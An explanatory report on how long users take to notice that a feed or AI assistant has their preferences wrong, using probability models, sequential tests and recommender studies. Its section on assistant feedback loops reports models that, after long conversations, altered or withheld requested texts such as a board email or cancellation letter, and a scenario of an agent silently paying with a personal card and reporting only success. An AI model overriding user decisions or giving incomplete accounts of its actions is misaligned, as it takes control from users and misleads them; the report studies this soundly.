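# How long users take to notice that a personal agent has their preferences wrong

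## What counts as a wrong preference model, and what counts as noticing it

A personal agent is software that chooses, filters or acts for one user. The term covers social network feeds, which select the posts a person sees, and newer AI assistants that book and pay for hotels. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes how such an assistant works. The user gives it a goal, and it searches booking sites, compares prices with what it has learned of the user's preferences and willingness to pay, and completes the purchase with stored payment details. Every personal agent relies on a preference model, which is whatever it uses to predict or represent what its user wants. Preference misspecification is a mismatch between that model and what the user actually wants, and it leads the agent to pursue the wrong thing.

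The results of a wrong preference model often look acceptable, such as a decent hotel when the user would have liked another one better. The error can therefore last for weeks or months, or permanently. The time to notice starts when the agent first acts on the wrong model and ends when the user recognizes that the model is wrong. No published study seems to have timed that interval directly for a personal agent. Researchers have measured related quantities: the detection rate (the share of wrong or altered choices that people report noticing), the gap between an immediate rating and a later one, how trust falls over a series of mistakes, and whether people correct the model when they can see it. For some public incidents, dates also show how many days passed between a change to a system and the first complaints.

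How long users take to notice depends heavily on the domain, so this report will not give a single figure. A listener skips a wrong song within seconds. If an agent chooses an insurance policy after misjudging how much risk its user will accept, the user may not notice for years. Users may never learn of a news story that their feed didn't show them.

### The model in a feed and in an assistant

In a recommender the preference model is a score learned from behaviour. X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code of its main feed. The system collects posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, and a neural network then predicts, for each post, how likely the user is to do various things with it. PPC Land, a trade news site, counts fifteen of these actions, among them liking, replying, clicking, lingering, blocking the author and pressing "not interested". The score is a weighted combination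 of the predictions, roughly

score(post) = Σ wₐ · P(user takes action a on the post),

where the weight wₐ is positive for actions such as a like and negative for actions such as a block. No term in the sum stands for the user being glad to have seen the post. The feed works from revealed preferences, that is, from what a user's past choices suggest they want.

An assistant's preference model is mostly text. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists its sources as custom instructions, saved memories, past chats, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Some of this consists of stated preferences, which are what a user says they want, for example in a written instruction. The system infers the rest. Another OpenAI help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI's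 *Dreaming* explains that since 2025 a background process has also compiled memories from many conversations. These are all forms of preference elicitation, which is any way of finding out what a user wants, whether by asking, observing choices or inferring from other data.

Users can read text but not learned weights, so an assistant is easier to audit than a feed. An audit here is a user's deliberate check of the preference model or of the choices it produces. Even an audit of an assistant is partial. OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a response may not show every factor that shaped it.

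### Four ways to be wrong

Some preference models are wrong from the first instruction because people leave things out when they state a goal, or use words that cover more than they mean. In *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a traveller asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight without defining either word. Or suppose someone tells a grocery agent to buy the cheapest brand, thinking only of washing-up liquid, and the agent buys the cheapest coffee as well.

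In other cases the agent has inferred something false. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that lets Google's Gemini assistant draw on a user's email and photos. The announcement warned that hundreds of pictures from a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user goes there out of love for a son. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's longer paper on the feature, adds the example of a receipt for heavy metal tickets bought as a present for a brother. Over-inference is the general term for attributing to a user traits or tastes that the evidence does not support. In a milder version, the trait is real but the agent gives it too much weight, so a fan of coffee shops who asks for a trip to Australia gets an itinerary of coffee shops.

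A model that was once right can also go out of date. Venkatachary's example is an anniversary dinner suggested for a partner the user has since left. OpenAI's is a traveller who is back from Singapore, asks for a takeaway that is still open, and gets a list of places serving at 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore. Those errors are easy to notice, but changes in taste and opinion are less obvious. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tested models trained on people's earlier answers against their later ones, and the error rate for one group of participants rose over time in three settings out of four. It can be hard to tell real change from noise, and if a person's answers merely waver, there may be no settled preference for the model to have missed.

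In the remaining kind of error, the agent pursues something easier to count than what the user wants, such as clicks. This can happen even when the agent has no false belief about any particular taste. For example, a user might open every post about a celebrity divorce but dislike the habit and want to see fewer of them. If the ranking gives clicks a positive weight, each click moves the next such post higher. Feeds do let users object, and the Knight First Amendment Institute found that the formula Twitter released in 2023 put a high weight on predicted negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". But users have to press the button, and they are unlikely to do so before noticing that something is wrong.

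Real cases mix these kinds. Long and Chilton describe a user whose company payment account is unavailable and who tells the agent to use their personal card this time. The agent proposes the personal card again on the next trip, the user accepts because it is convenient, and after a while the user is routinely advancing money to their employer. An instruction meant for one occasion has become a default. This is a small instance of lock-in, in which acting on a wrong preference model changes the user's preferences, data or options so that the error becomes harder to see or undo. Here the data changed, because each acceptance looked like further evidence for the default.

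The starting point for measuring how long users take to notice also depends on the kind of error. For a bad instruction or a false inference, it is the first action taken on it. For an outdated model, it is the first action after the user changed, and users may be unable to say when that was. For a stand-in such as clicks, it is when the feed first ranked anything for that person, so the user has no earlier period to compare with.

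### From the error to the correction

Take the golf photos again. Before anyone corrects the model, several things have to happen in order:

1. The agent errs. It plans a holiday around a golf resort.
2. A sign of the error reaches the user. The plan has to show the golf, and the user has to read that far.
3. The user sees that this one choice is off.
4. The user concludes that the model is wrong ("it has me down as a golfer") and does not settle for some other explanation ("that resort must be popular").
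5. The user reports or corrects it, for instance with Woodward's suggested wording, "I don't like golf".

The time to notice ends at step 4. Step 5 may come much later or not at all, and it does not always work. Venkatachary concedes that a user may say "I don't usually eat steak" and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Designers have tended to concentrate on the end of this sequence. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) observe in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that guidelines for AI products often recommend easy ways to dismiss or undo a choice, although users cannot undo a choice they have not noticed. Users who do notice a choice must then judge it, and the interface may give them very little information to help. One of the paper's examples shows how wide the gap between steps 3 and 4 can be. Glassman searched Google for the probability of twins by maternal age and got an AI-written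 answer that covered only women of 35 and over. She was signed in and belonged to that age group. The system may have tailored the answer to her or copied a gap in its source, but she could not tell which, and only the first would have been a fault in a preference model.

Most studies measure only one of these steps. Memory benchmarks cover only step 1. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI figures in which ChatGPT's preference adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and its long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. That still leaves many errors for users to notice, but the figures don't measure how many they do notice.

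An agent can supply the sign in step 2 itself by asking a question. The experiments in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) suggest that it may stop asking when a question would help most. Agents that asked only before acting avoided large early mistakes. But after the user's preferences changed, they rarely asked for clarification, even though they were systematically wrong, because nothing seemed ambiguous given their stored beliefs. Agents that took feedback after acting could overwrite the old beliefs, but only once they had made a mistake and someone had objected to it.

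Step 3 is the easiest to test in a laboratory. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) used 40 pairs of storyboards of daily situations, each pair with a personalized and a non-personalized response, and found that people could detect the personalization even in short texts. Participants saw both versions, whereas a user at home sees only one. Work on choice blindness, the failure to report that an experimenter has secretly swapped one's choice for the rejected option, tests the same step under harder conditions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to judge AI output immediately and again later. The two judgments often differed, and the later ones could reflect what had happened when people acted on the output. A survey shown right after the response will miss what people recognize only after acting on it.

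No study measures step 4 well. The closest may be the human study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), where participants read the logs of a simulated week with an agent and gave ratings at Days 2, 4 and 7. The misalignment was in how far the agent stepped in, for example by finishing work that the user wanted to do alone. Mean trust stayed high when the agent kept to the user's preference and declined when it repeatedly did not. A steady loss of trust looks like people concluding that the problem is more than one bad choice. But the participants were reading logs, and their task was to judge the agent. A user who meets the same errors over a real week, while busy with other things, could well lose trust later.

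### Why omissions leave less trace

When the agent makes a bad pick, such as the wrong coffee, the item arrives and step 2 happens without any effort from the user. But if the agent wrongly leaves out an option, nothing arrives, and the user has to learn of that option from somewhere else.

Users seem to notice that an answer has left something out mainly when something else on the screen contradicts it. When Glassman searched for twin rates, she saw figures between 5.1% and 6.9% for various age brackets over 35. They seemed surprisingly high to her, but they came with a source and fitted what she already suspected about older mothers. She learned only from the source page that the figures described women using assisted reproduction, and that the rate for women under 35, which the answer had dropped, was higher still. Nothing on the results page indicated either fact. Glassman and colleagues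 note that a reader would have filled the gap with their own expectation, possibly without being aware of it. Her search on folate in pregnancy went better because Google happened to show two extracted answers whose doses differed tenfold, which led her to check the sources.

Personal agents constantly omit options, since choosing one thing means passing over the rest. An unexamined choice is one the agent made and the user never compared with the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues imagine a travel agent that reserves an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews. They are concerned with companies that steer users for profit, but an honest mistake about the user's budget would look the same to the user. The same problem is built into feeds. All the signals in X's score, including the negative ones, are reactions to a post, so a user can press "not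 interested" on a post they were shown but has no button for flagging one that was left out.

Reports of success can also hide a choice the agent made. In another of Long and Chilton's scenarios, an agent finds that the company account has expired, pays for a flight with the user's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. They also describe how a few good bookings might change a user's habits: "I now check only the summary, not the full itinerary". These are illustrations, not data, but if they are right, a good record lengthens the time to notice the next error because the user stops checking the details that would reveal it.

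### Experience goods and credence goods

Economists have long classified goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson drew the main distinction in 1970, between search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience goods, whose quality they learn only through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Repairs are the standard example. If a car needs an adjustment and the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the customer drives away satisfied. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that the customer can observe only whether the problem still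 exists, and if it is gone, can't tell the right treatment from an excessive one. Similarly, a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the route was longer than necessary.

An agent's choices usually have both experience and credence qualities. When an agent books a hotel, the comfort of the bed is an experience quality, which the user can judge after one night. Whether a better hotel was available at the same price is a credence quality, which the user can't judge from the stay. Users will probably notice a mistake about the first kind quickly, but take very long to notice one about the second, and perhaps never notice it.

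The comparison is inexact because the expert in the economists' account knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and may cheat. With a personal agent, the user more often knows the need while the agent knows the options, and the agent can be wrong without being dishonest. In both cases, satisfaction is weak evidence of a right choice. The survey by Dulleck and Kerschbamer cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Comparing the groups can reveal such a gap even if no individual patient ever has cause to complain.

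One survey opens with the advice to ask a mechanic for the old part after a replacement. The customer can then see that the part was replaced and, with enough knowledge of cars, whether the old one was defective. For a personal agent, the equivalent would be a list of the options it rejected, which would help only a user who read it.

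## How long noticing should take: a calculation

Simple probability can give a rough estimate of the delay, which has not been measured directly. The inputs are guesses, so every number below is illustrative unless it comes from a named study. The calculation still shows which inputs matter most, and that ordinary assumptions can produce delays of a year or more.

### Waiting for the first spotted error

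Suppose an agent makes k decisions a week, and a share m of them are wrong. The user inspects a share v of all the decisions, and has a chance d of spotting a wrong one on inspection. Each decision then has a chance m·v·d of revealing an error to the user. If something has a chance θ of happening on each trial, the average number of trials until it first happens is 1/θ, which follows from a formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number*. Dividing by the number of decisions a week gives

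expected wait = 1 / (k · m · v · d) weeks.

If k = 20 and m, v and d are all 0.1, the user notices an error in one of every 1,000 decisions. The agent takes 50 weeks to make that many, so the average user waits about a year. A user who inspected every decision would wait 5 weeks. The value of d is close to the 9% detection rate in one experiment that secretly swapped people's choices.

Half of these users would spot an error within 35 weeks, but one in eight would still have spotted none after two years. By the time a user spots their first error, the agent has made 1/(v·d), or 100, wrong choices on average. That number doesn't depend on m, so a more accurate agent would make just as many wrong choices before the user noticed, but over a longer period.

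This assumes that v and d stay the same as the agent improves, but v probably falls. In a small formative study in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants were content to confirm an agent's steps less often when it was accurate. Fatigue has a similar effect. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that they had given up reviewing agents' logs because of time pressure or information overload, and that they became less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how common the habit is.

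MovieLens, a film recommendation site at the University of Minnesota, showed members optional prompts on its homepage asking how they expected to rate particular films. Members left 98.8% of 3.0 million prompts unanswered (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *You Know What You Will Like*). Answering such a question is different from inspecting an agent's choice, but if users inspected choices about as rarely as members answered these prompts, v would be near 0.01 and the wait would be 500 weeks.

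How d changes is less clear. In laboratory searches, people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. If d fell by the same proportion as in that experiment, a fiftyfold fall in m would make the wait about 66 times as long. However, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers. Users of an agent rarely get such feedback, so the effect may be weak for them.

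Search experiments also suggest a higher value of d than 0.1. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of rare targets, so they may find up to 60%. With d = 0.6, the wait falls from 50 weeks to about 8. But those observers knew what they were looking for, whereas a user glancing at a hotel booking may not be looking for anything in particular.

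### From one bad choice to a wrong model

The time to notice runs until the user blames the agent's model of their preferences. One bad choice is weak evidence that the model is wrong, because even an agent with a perfect model of someone's taste will sometimes book a hotel for the week its lift breaks.

How much evidence would a careful user need? The statistician Abraham Wald worked out an economical way to answer this kind of question in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose that 10% of outcomes disappoint under a right model and 20% under a wrong one. The test then runs as follows:

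1. Start a score at 1.
2. After each outcome, multiply the score by how much more likely that outcome is under a wrong model. A disappointment is twice as likely (20% against 10%), so it doubles the score. A satisfactory outcome is slightly less likely (80% against 90%), so it multiplies the score by 0.89.
3. If the score reaches 19, conclude that the model is wrong. If it falls to 1/19, conclude that the model is right. Otherwise wait for the next outcome.

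The limits are set by the error rates the user will accept, here a 5% chance of rejecting a right model and a 5% chance of accepting a wrong one, which give a ratio of 95/5, or 19. Five disappointments in a row at the start would be enough to reject the model. But six satisfactory outcomes roughly cancel one disappointment, and even the wrong model satisfies the user four times in five, so the score usually climbs slowly.

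*Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) uses a standard formula for the average number of outcomes in this test. When the model really is wrong, it is

E(N) = [β ln(β/(1−α)) + (1−β) ln((1−β)/α)] / [p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1−p₁) ln((1−p₁)/(1−p₀))],

where p₀ and p₁ are the disappointment rates under a right and a wrong model, α is the chance of condemning a right model, and β is the chance of clearing a wrong one. The bottom of the fraction is the average evidence in one outcome. With rates of 10% and 20% the user needs about 60 judged outcomes. With 10% and 13% the user needs about 570, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the rates. A mildly wrong model is therefore very hard to notice from its results.

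How long that takes depends on how often the user forms a verdict:

| What the user judges | 10% against 20% (60 outcomes) | 10% against 13% (570 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|
| A feed, one verdict a day | 2 months | 19 months |
| A grocery order, one verdict a week | 14 months | 11 years |
| An insurance policy, one verdict a year | 60 years | 570 years |

A user who judges each of 20 groceries a week separately could make 60 judgments in three weeks, but items in one order are not independent evidence if the agent chose them all based on the same mistaken belief. The insurance row is, if anything, optimistic, because a policy has mostly credence qualities, which buyers can't easily judge even after purchase, and a year without a claim may give the user nothing to judge.

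These figures are close to the lowest possible. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer outcomes on average. The true averages are a little above 60 and 570 because Wald's limits are approximations. The score tends to jump past a limit instead of landing on it, as *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains. A user who gives an agent a fixed trial period before deciding will generally need longer. To tell a 50% rate from a 60% rate with 5% error rates, a fixed trial needs 280 observations and the sequential test needs about 139 on average, according to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

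That example has the same ten-point gap as 10% against 20%, but the gap takes more than twice as many outcomes to notice. When half of all outcomes disappoint anyway, one more disappointment is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. So a wrong model should be harder to notice in a domain where even good choices often fail, such as films, than in one where they rarely do, such as groceries.

Users take longer to notice when they inspect only some decisions. A user who inspects a tenth of 20 weekly decisions forms two verdicts a week, and needs 30 weeks for 60 verdicts and five and a half years for 570. Overlooking bad outcomes delays noticing even more. If the user registers only one disappointment in ten, rates of 10% and 20% look like 1% and 2%. For that comparison, the University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* gives an average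 of 607 outcomes, even with a looser 10% chance of accepting a wrong model. At two verdicts a week, that takes nearly six years.

### When a good model goes out of date

Wald's test assumes the model is either right or wrong from the start. If the model is right at first and goes out of date later, the evidence from the good period delays detection. A user who gave one verdict a day on a feed and kept Wald's score without ever stopping would typically have a score below 1/500,000 after a good year. If the disappointment rate then doubled to 20%, the user would need about another year to bring the score back up to 19.

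Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection. The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page proposed for quality control in factories. It works with the logarithm of the score and makes one alteration, which is that the total can never fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ).

Here ℓₙ is +0.69 after a disappointment and −0.12 after a satisfactory outcome, the logarithms of the two multipliers above. The alarm goes off when W reaches a chosen threshold. A good year does not delay a later alarm, because W stays near zero for most of that year. In the feed example, a user who accepts about one false alarm in 1,000 days would notice the change after roughly 60 days rather than a year.

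A lower threshold brings quicker detection but more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 500 random observations around an average of 0, followed by observations around 0.1. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations, which the paper notes would be two months of daily samples. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112, long before the shift. In *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), a different procedure took around 500 observations to detect a shift of the same size. Part of that difference is due to the method and part to luck, which would also lead one of two equally attentive users to notice sooner than the other.

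Xie and colleagues give the general rule that, when false alarms are rare, the delay grows in proportion to |ln α|/D, where α is now the rate of false alarms per outcome and D is the average evidence in one outcome once the model is wrong. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 50 outcomes to the delay for a jump from 10% to 20%, and about 500 for a jump from 10% to 13%. The acceptable rate depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A user can tolerate many if each one means spending a minute rereading a list of saved memories, but far fewer if each one means wiping years of listening history because of a run of bad luck.

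Tastes also tend to change gradually, whereas these examples assume a sudden change. A CUSUM tally set up to catch a rise to 20% does not start to climb, on average, until the disappointment rate passes about 14.5%. If the rate rises from 10% by one point a month, it takes more than four months to reach that level. Meanwhile, the user's preferences may move towards what the agent supplies, in which case the disappointments might never come.

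### Users disagree with themselves

Even when an agent's model of a user is right, some disappointments come from the user, because people rate the same thing differently on different days as their attention, motivation and circumstances change. Researchers measure this variation by asking people to rate the same thing more than once. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) summarises one such experiment, in which people rated the same films at three different times and in varying orders so that the researchers could identify and remove the noise.

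Chen and colleagues provide newer figures from 1,444 cases in which a MovieLens member rated the same film twice, a median of 3.0 years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 but were identical only 49% of the time on a half-star scale. The first and second ratings put a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. Three years is long enough for tastes to change, so not all of the disagreement is noise. Members who bothered to rate a film again may also be more careful than most.

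Noise of this kind can hide real differences between recommenders. *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (2017) had people rate the same film trailers in five separate trials and found that they could not reproduce their own ratings. It then scored three sample recommenders against each trial's answers. One of the three could rank best or worst depending on the trial, even though the people and trailers were the same. If the ranking is that unstable when everyone's ratings can be compared directly, one person relying on memory will struggle to tell a good model from a poor one.

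Random errors in a user's verdicts lengthen the delay. Suppose a tenth of the verdicts flip, so that a good choice sometimes seems bad and a bad one good. Disappointment rates of 10% and 20% then become 18% and 26%, and the average number of outcomes needed in Wald's test rises from 60 to about 135. If a fifth of verdicts flip, the rates become 26% and 32%, and the average is close to 300. A tenth seems a reasonable guess, given the 14% of reversed orderings in the MovieLens data.

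Users can still detect a large, consistent error. Among the films that members went on to rate, MovieLens's predictions were 0.51 stars too high on average, and films it had predicted at five stars averaged 3.8. Suppose a member compared every prediction with their own later rating, and the errors had a standard deviation of one star. The version of Wald's test for numerical ratings would need about 20 films to distinguish a 0.51-star bias from none. At one film a week, that would take about five months. The members' own guesses, made before they saw the films, were almost unbiased, so people do seem to know enough about their tastes to notice such an error.

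### What real users do differently

Few people do this bookkeeping, and experiments suggest that people track changing probabilities poorly even when they have nothing else to do. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, showed participants 2,000 draws from a box of coloured rings and asked them after each draw to estimate the share that were blue. The share kept changing. In the first experiment, nobody told participants that it could change, and their estimates were off by 25 to 33 percentage points on average. In an earlier study of the same task, where participants knew the share might change, the average error was about 16 points. A user whose agent has worked well for a year is more like the uninformed participants, with no reason to suspect a change.

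The participants also went long stretches without changing their estimates, though this may make it look as if they were learning less than they were. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* compares two experiments. People revised their reported estimate once every 18.1 observations in one, and once every 1.4 in the other, where revising took less effort. People may keep a rough tally in their heads without acting on it. But observations in these experiments follow one another quickly, while a grocery order comes once a week, which leaves much more time to forget.

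A forgetful user might instead follow a crude rule, such as blaming the model after three disappointments in a row. At a 20% disappointment rate, this rule takes 155 outcomes on average to detect a problem, against roughly 60 for CUSUM with a similar rate of false alarms. For a daily feed, that is five months instead of two. At a 13% disappointment rate, the same rule takes over 500 outcomes.

Other users react only to single outcomes. Factories once did the same with the Shewhart chart, which compares each measurement with a limit and ignores the earlier ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that it can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes. An ordinary disappointment only doubles Wald's score, so one alone could never show that the agent's model is wrong, but a glaring error could. Suppose an agent orders steak for a lifelong vegetarian, and such an order has a one in 1,000 chance under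 a right model and a one in ten chance under a wrong one. That order raises the score from 1 to 100, which is enough for the user to conclude that the model is wrong.

The waiting-time formula also applies to glaring errors, with m as the share of decisions that are glaringly wrong. If that share is one in 500 and the user always notices such errors, the user of an agent that makes 20 decisions a week will notice one after 25 weeks on average. Many users probably notice this way, so the delay depends less on how wrong the model is overall than on whether it ever produces something absurd. A model whose errors are all mild, such as always choosing a slightly too expensive hotel, may never do so.

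People can also conclude too much from one mistake. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people became averse to relying on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Such users would notice a wrong model sooner than the calculation predicts, but would also abandon many correct ones.

Finally, the calculation assumes that users don't learn about errors from each other. If 1,000 people receive the same faulty update and each would take 50 weeks on average to spot an error, the first of them will spot one after about eight hours. Friends, journalists and online forums can then tell everyone else, if they can distinguish the real error from mistaken complaints. With a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 of 1,000 users would complain even if the agent had their preferences right. Users get far less of this help with errors that affect only them. If an agent wrongly records that someone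 plays golf, the only other people likely to see the results are those who go on holiday with them.

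## Why clicks can hide the error and preferences can move towards it

The calculation above assumes that a wrong model keeps producing disappointments and that the user's preferences don't change in the meantime. Neither has to be true. An agent that learns from clicks may count a user's bad habits as approval, and a user who lives with an agent's choices for long enough may come to like them.

### An impulsive side and a deliberate side

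Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) open *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them, while the guest is hoping the host will take the bowl away. The host means well, and they likewise assume a platform that only wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from misreading behaviour, not from seeking profit. Any personal agent that learns from clicks would make the same mistake, as would a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed on the user's behalf using only the user's behaviour.

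The model gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and treats the deliberate side's preferences as the real ones. A visit to a feed goes like this:

1. The deliberate side estimates whether a visit is worthwhile, and stays away if it isn't.
2. Each item that the deliberate side still wants has an average value of v̄. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
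3. After each item, the deliberate side wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The user can leave only after an item that lacks this appeal.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. An average visit has a wanted part, 1/(1−q) items long, and an unwanted part, p/(1−p) items long, which gives

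items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p).

Moreishness adds to the first quantity and takes away from the second. Suppose that v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An agent that maximizes viewing will settle on a moreishness of 0.8, where the user gains nothing. The paper proves this for any starting values, as long as only moreishness varies. If moreishness rises slightly further, the user quits altogether, so engagement in the agent's data rises steadily and then drops to zero.

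Suppose the platform improves its content so that the deliberate side stays interested for longer, with q rising from 0.5 to 0.67 and p staying at 0. Visits again lengthen from two items to three, but the benefit rises from 4 to 6. If the platform had raised p to 0.5 instead, visits would have lengthened by the same amount but the benefit would have fallen to 3, so the platform can't distinguish the two changes by session length alone.

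Moreishness isn't always bad, since moreish content may also be better. If v̄ rises with p, for example as 3 + 2p, the benefit rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls. Viewing rises throughout, to about 9.5 items. Clicks can also mislead when the impulsive side plays no role, because some content takes longer and delivers less, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

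In this model the agent can't see the error, but the user can, because their deliberate side correctly estimates what a visit is worth. Real users may estimate less accurately. With p at 0.9, a user who failed to notice the problem would view 11 items a visit and lose 5 units of benefit each time, while the agent would record its highest engagement yet. At p = 0.75, even a user who estimates correctly has no reason to leave, because a benefit of 1 is still better than staying away, and they never see the feed that would have given them a benefit of 4.

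### Data that would tell the two apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra data, though they did not try them on real users. One is a short survey after each session. Satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is larger than p, and eventually falls if p is larger. A platform collects far fewer survey answers than clicks, but it may need only enough to learn whether q or p is larger.

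A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table's third row, users want two items and view five. The surplus of three equals p/(1−p), so the platform can calculate p directly from it. But zero surplus would be a poor goal, because people who never visit have no unwanted time either.

The number of people who come back is also informative, because as moreishness rises, people with something better to do stop visiting while those who remain stay longer. A platform that averages time spent only over active users will miss the departures.

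Suggesting a break is a more direct test, because a user who wants more will carry on, while one who was only hooked will often leave. Autoplay removes breaks, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Users could run the break test themselves by setting a reminder and counting how often they close the app when it appears.

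### Learning only from what the agent chose to show

Users also can't click on what the agent never showed them, so the absence of a click doesn't always mean dislike. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, calls the resulting distortion exposure bias.

Suppose a restaurant agent is choosing between a Thai restaurant its user would enjoy nine times in ten and an Italian one they would enjoy eight times in ten. It tries the Thai restaurant once, on a bad night, and always books the Italian one after that. Its records now show one bad Thai dinner and a user who enjoys eight in ten of their Italian dinners. The agent never gets evidence against this choice, because it never tries the Thai restaurant again. The user has to notice that two dinners in ten disappoint them, when only one in ten would at the Thai restaurant.

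Retraining on the same records won't necessarily fix the problem. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) points out that users' behaviour on a platform already reflects what the recommender showed them, so their underlying preferences are hard to infer. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how later models then keep recommending items similar to past ones. An item's score also depends on what it is shown beside, so a good film that always appears next to a blockbuster will look unpopular. Some methods can stop past exposure from affecting the final ranking, but it may still be wrong for other reasons.

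Assistants have a similar loop, because they act on an accumulated picture of the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what happens when a new instruction conflicts with that picture. In one scenario, a simulated executive spent ten rounds of conversation with a language model discussing the past removal of a senior employee, then asked for a text that went against the view they had reached. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, produced a usable text in 197 of 270 runs, and 71 of those texts contained unrequested changes. When five of the models received the request with no earlier conversation, they complied every time. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 replies, 9 carried out the decision, 36 were emails that announced a pause or a delay, and 45 withheld the email.

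Yang then ran an experiment in which 360 people asked an assistant for a letter cancelling an investment. The assistant's replies were scripted, not generated by a live model. For 60 of the participants, the assistant wrote a letter that announced a suspension instead, and 45 of them sent it. Eleven of those 45 still said at the end that they intended to cancel. They may have overlooked the change or decided to let it pass, while the others may have noticed it and been persuaded. In real use, the letter would join the history that the assistant draws on next time, where it would look like evidence that the user had never been set on cancelling.

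Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a loop that runs through a whole population. People tell a language model what they believe, the model learns from them and repeats it, and they take the repetition for independent confirmation. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting with one model and N−1 users, everyone ends up confidently wrong if

(N−1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1,

where λ₁ is the model's trust in each user and λ₂ is each user's trust in the model, and 1 means as much trust as in one's own beliefs. With 100 users, both need only exceed 0.1. With a single user, the product of the two must exceed 1, so at least one side has to trust the other more than itself. That makes this kind of lock-in harder to produce between one person and one agent, though a user who defers heavily to an assistant could still meet the condition.

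The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed ChatGPT logs from 167,062 users and found that the range of moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages narrowed over time with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the heaviest users, all six measures fell after model updates, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The study is about shared beliefs, so it provides little evidence on whether an agent can lock in one person's taste in hotels.

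### When taste follows the feed

An agent can also be right about a user's taste while changing it, unlike the restaurant agent, which was wrong about a taste that stayed fixed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item shifted slightly each time the item appeared, depending on whether the user clicked. For some items, these shifts reinforced themselves. The system showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Four of the five recommenders tested soon narrowed to the same five self-reinforcing items, while the fifth, which chose at random, did not. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly pushed them to extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks.

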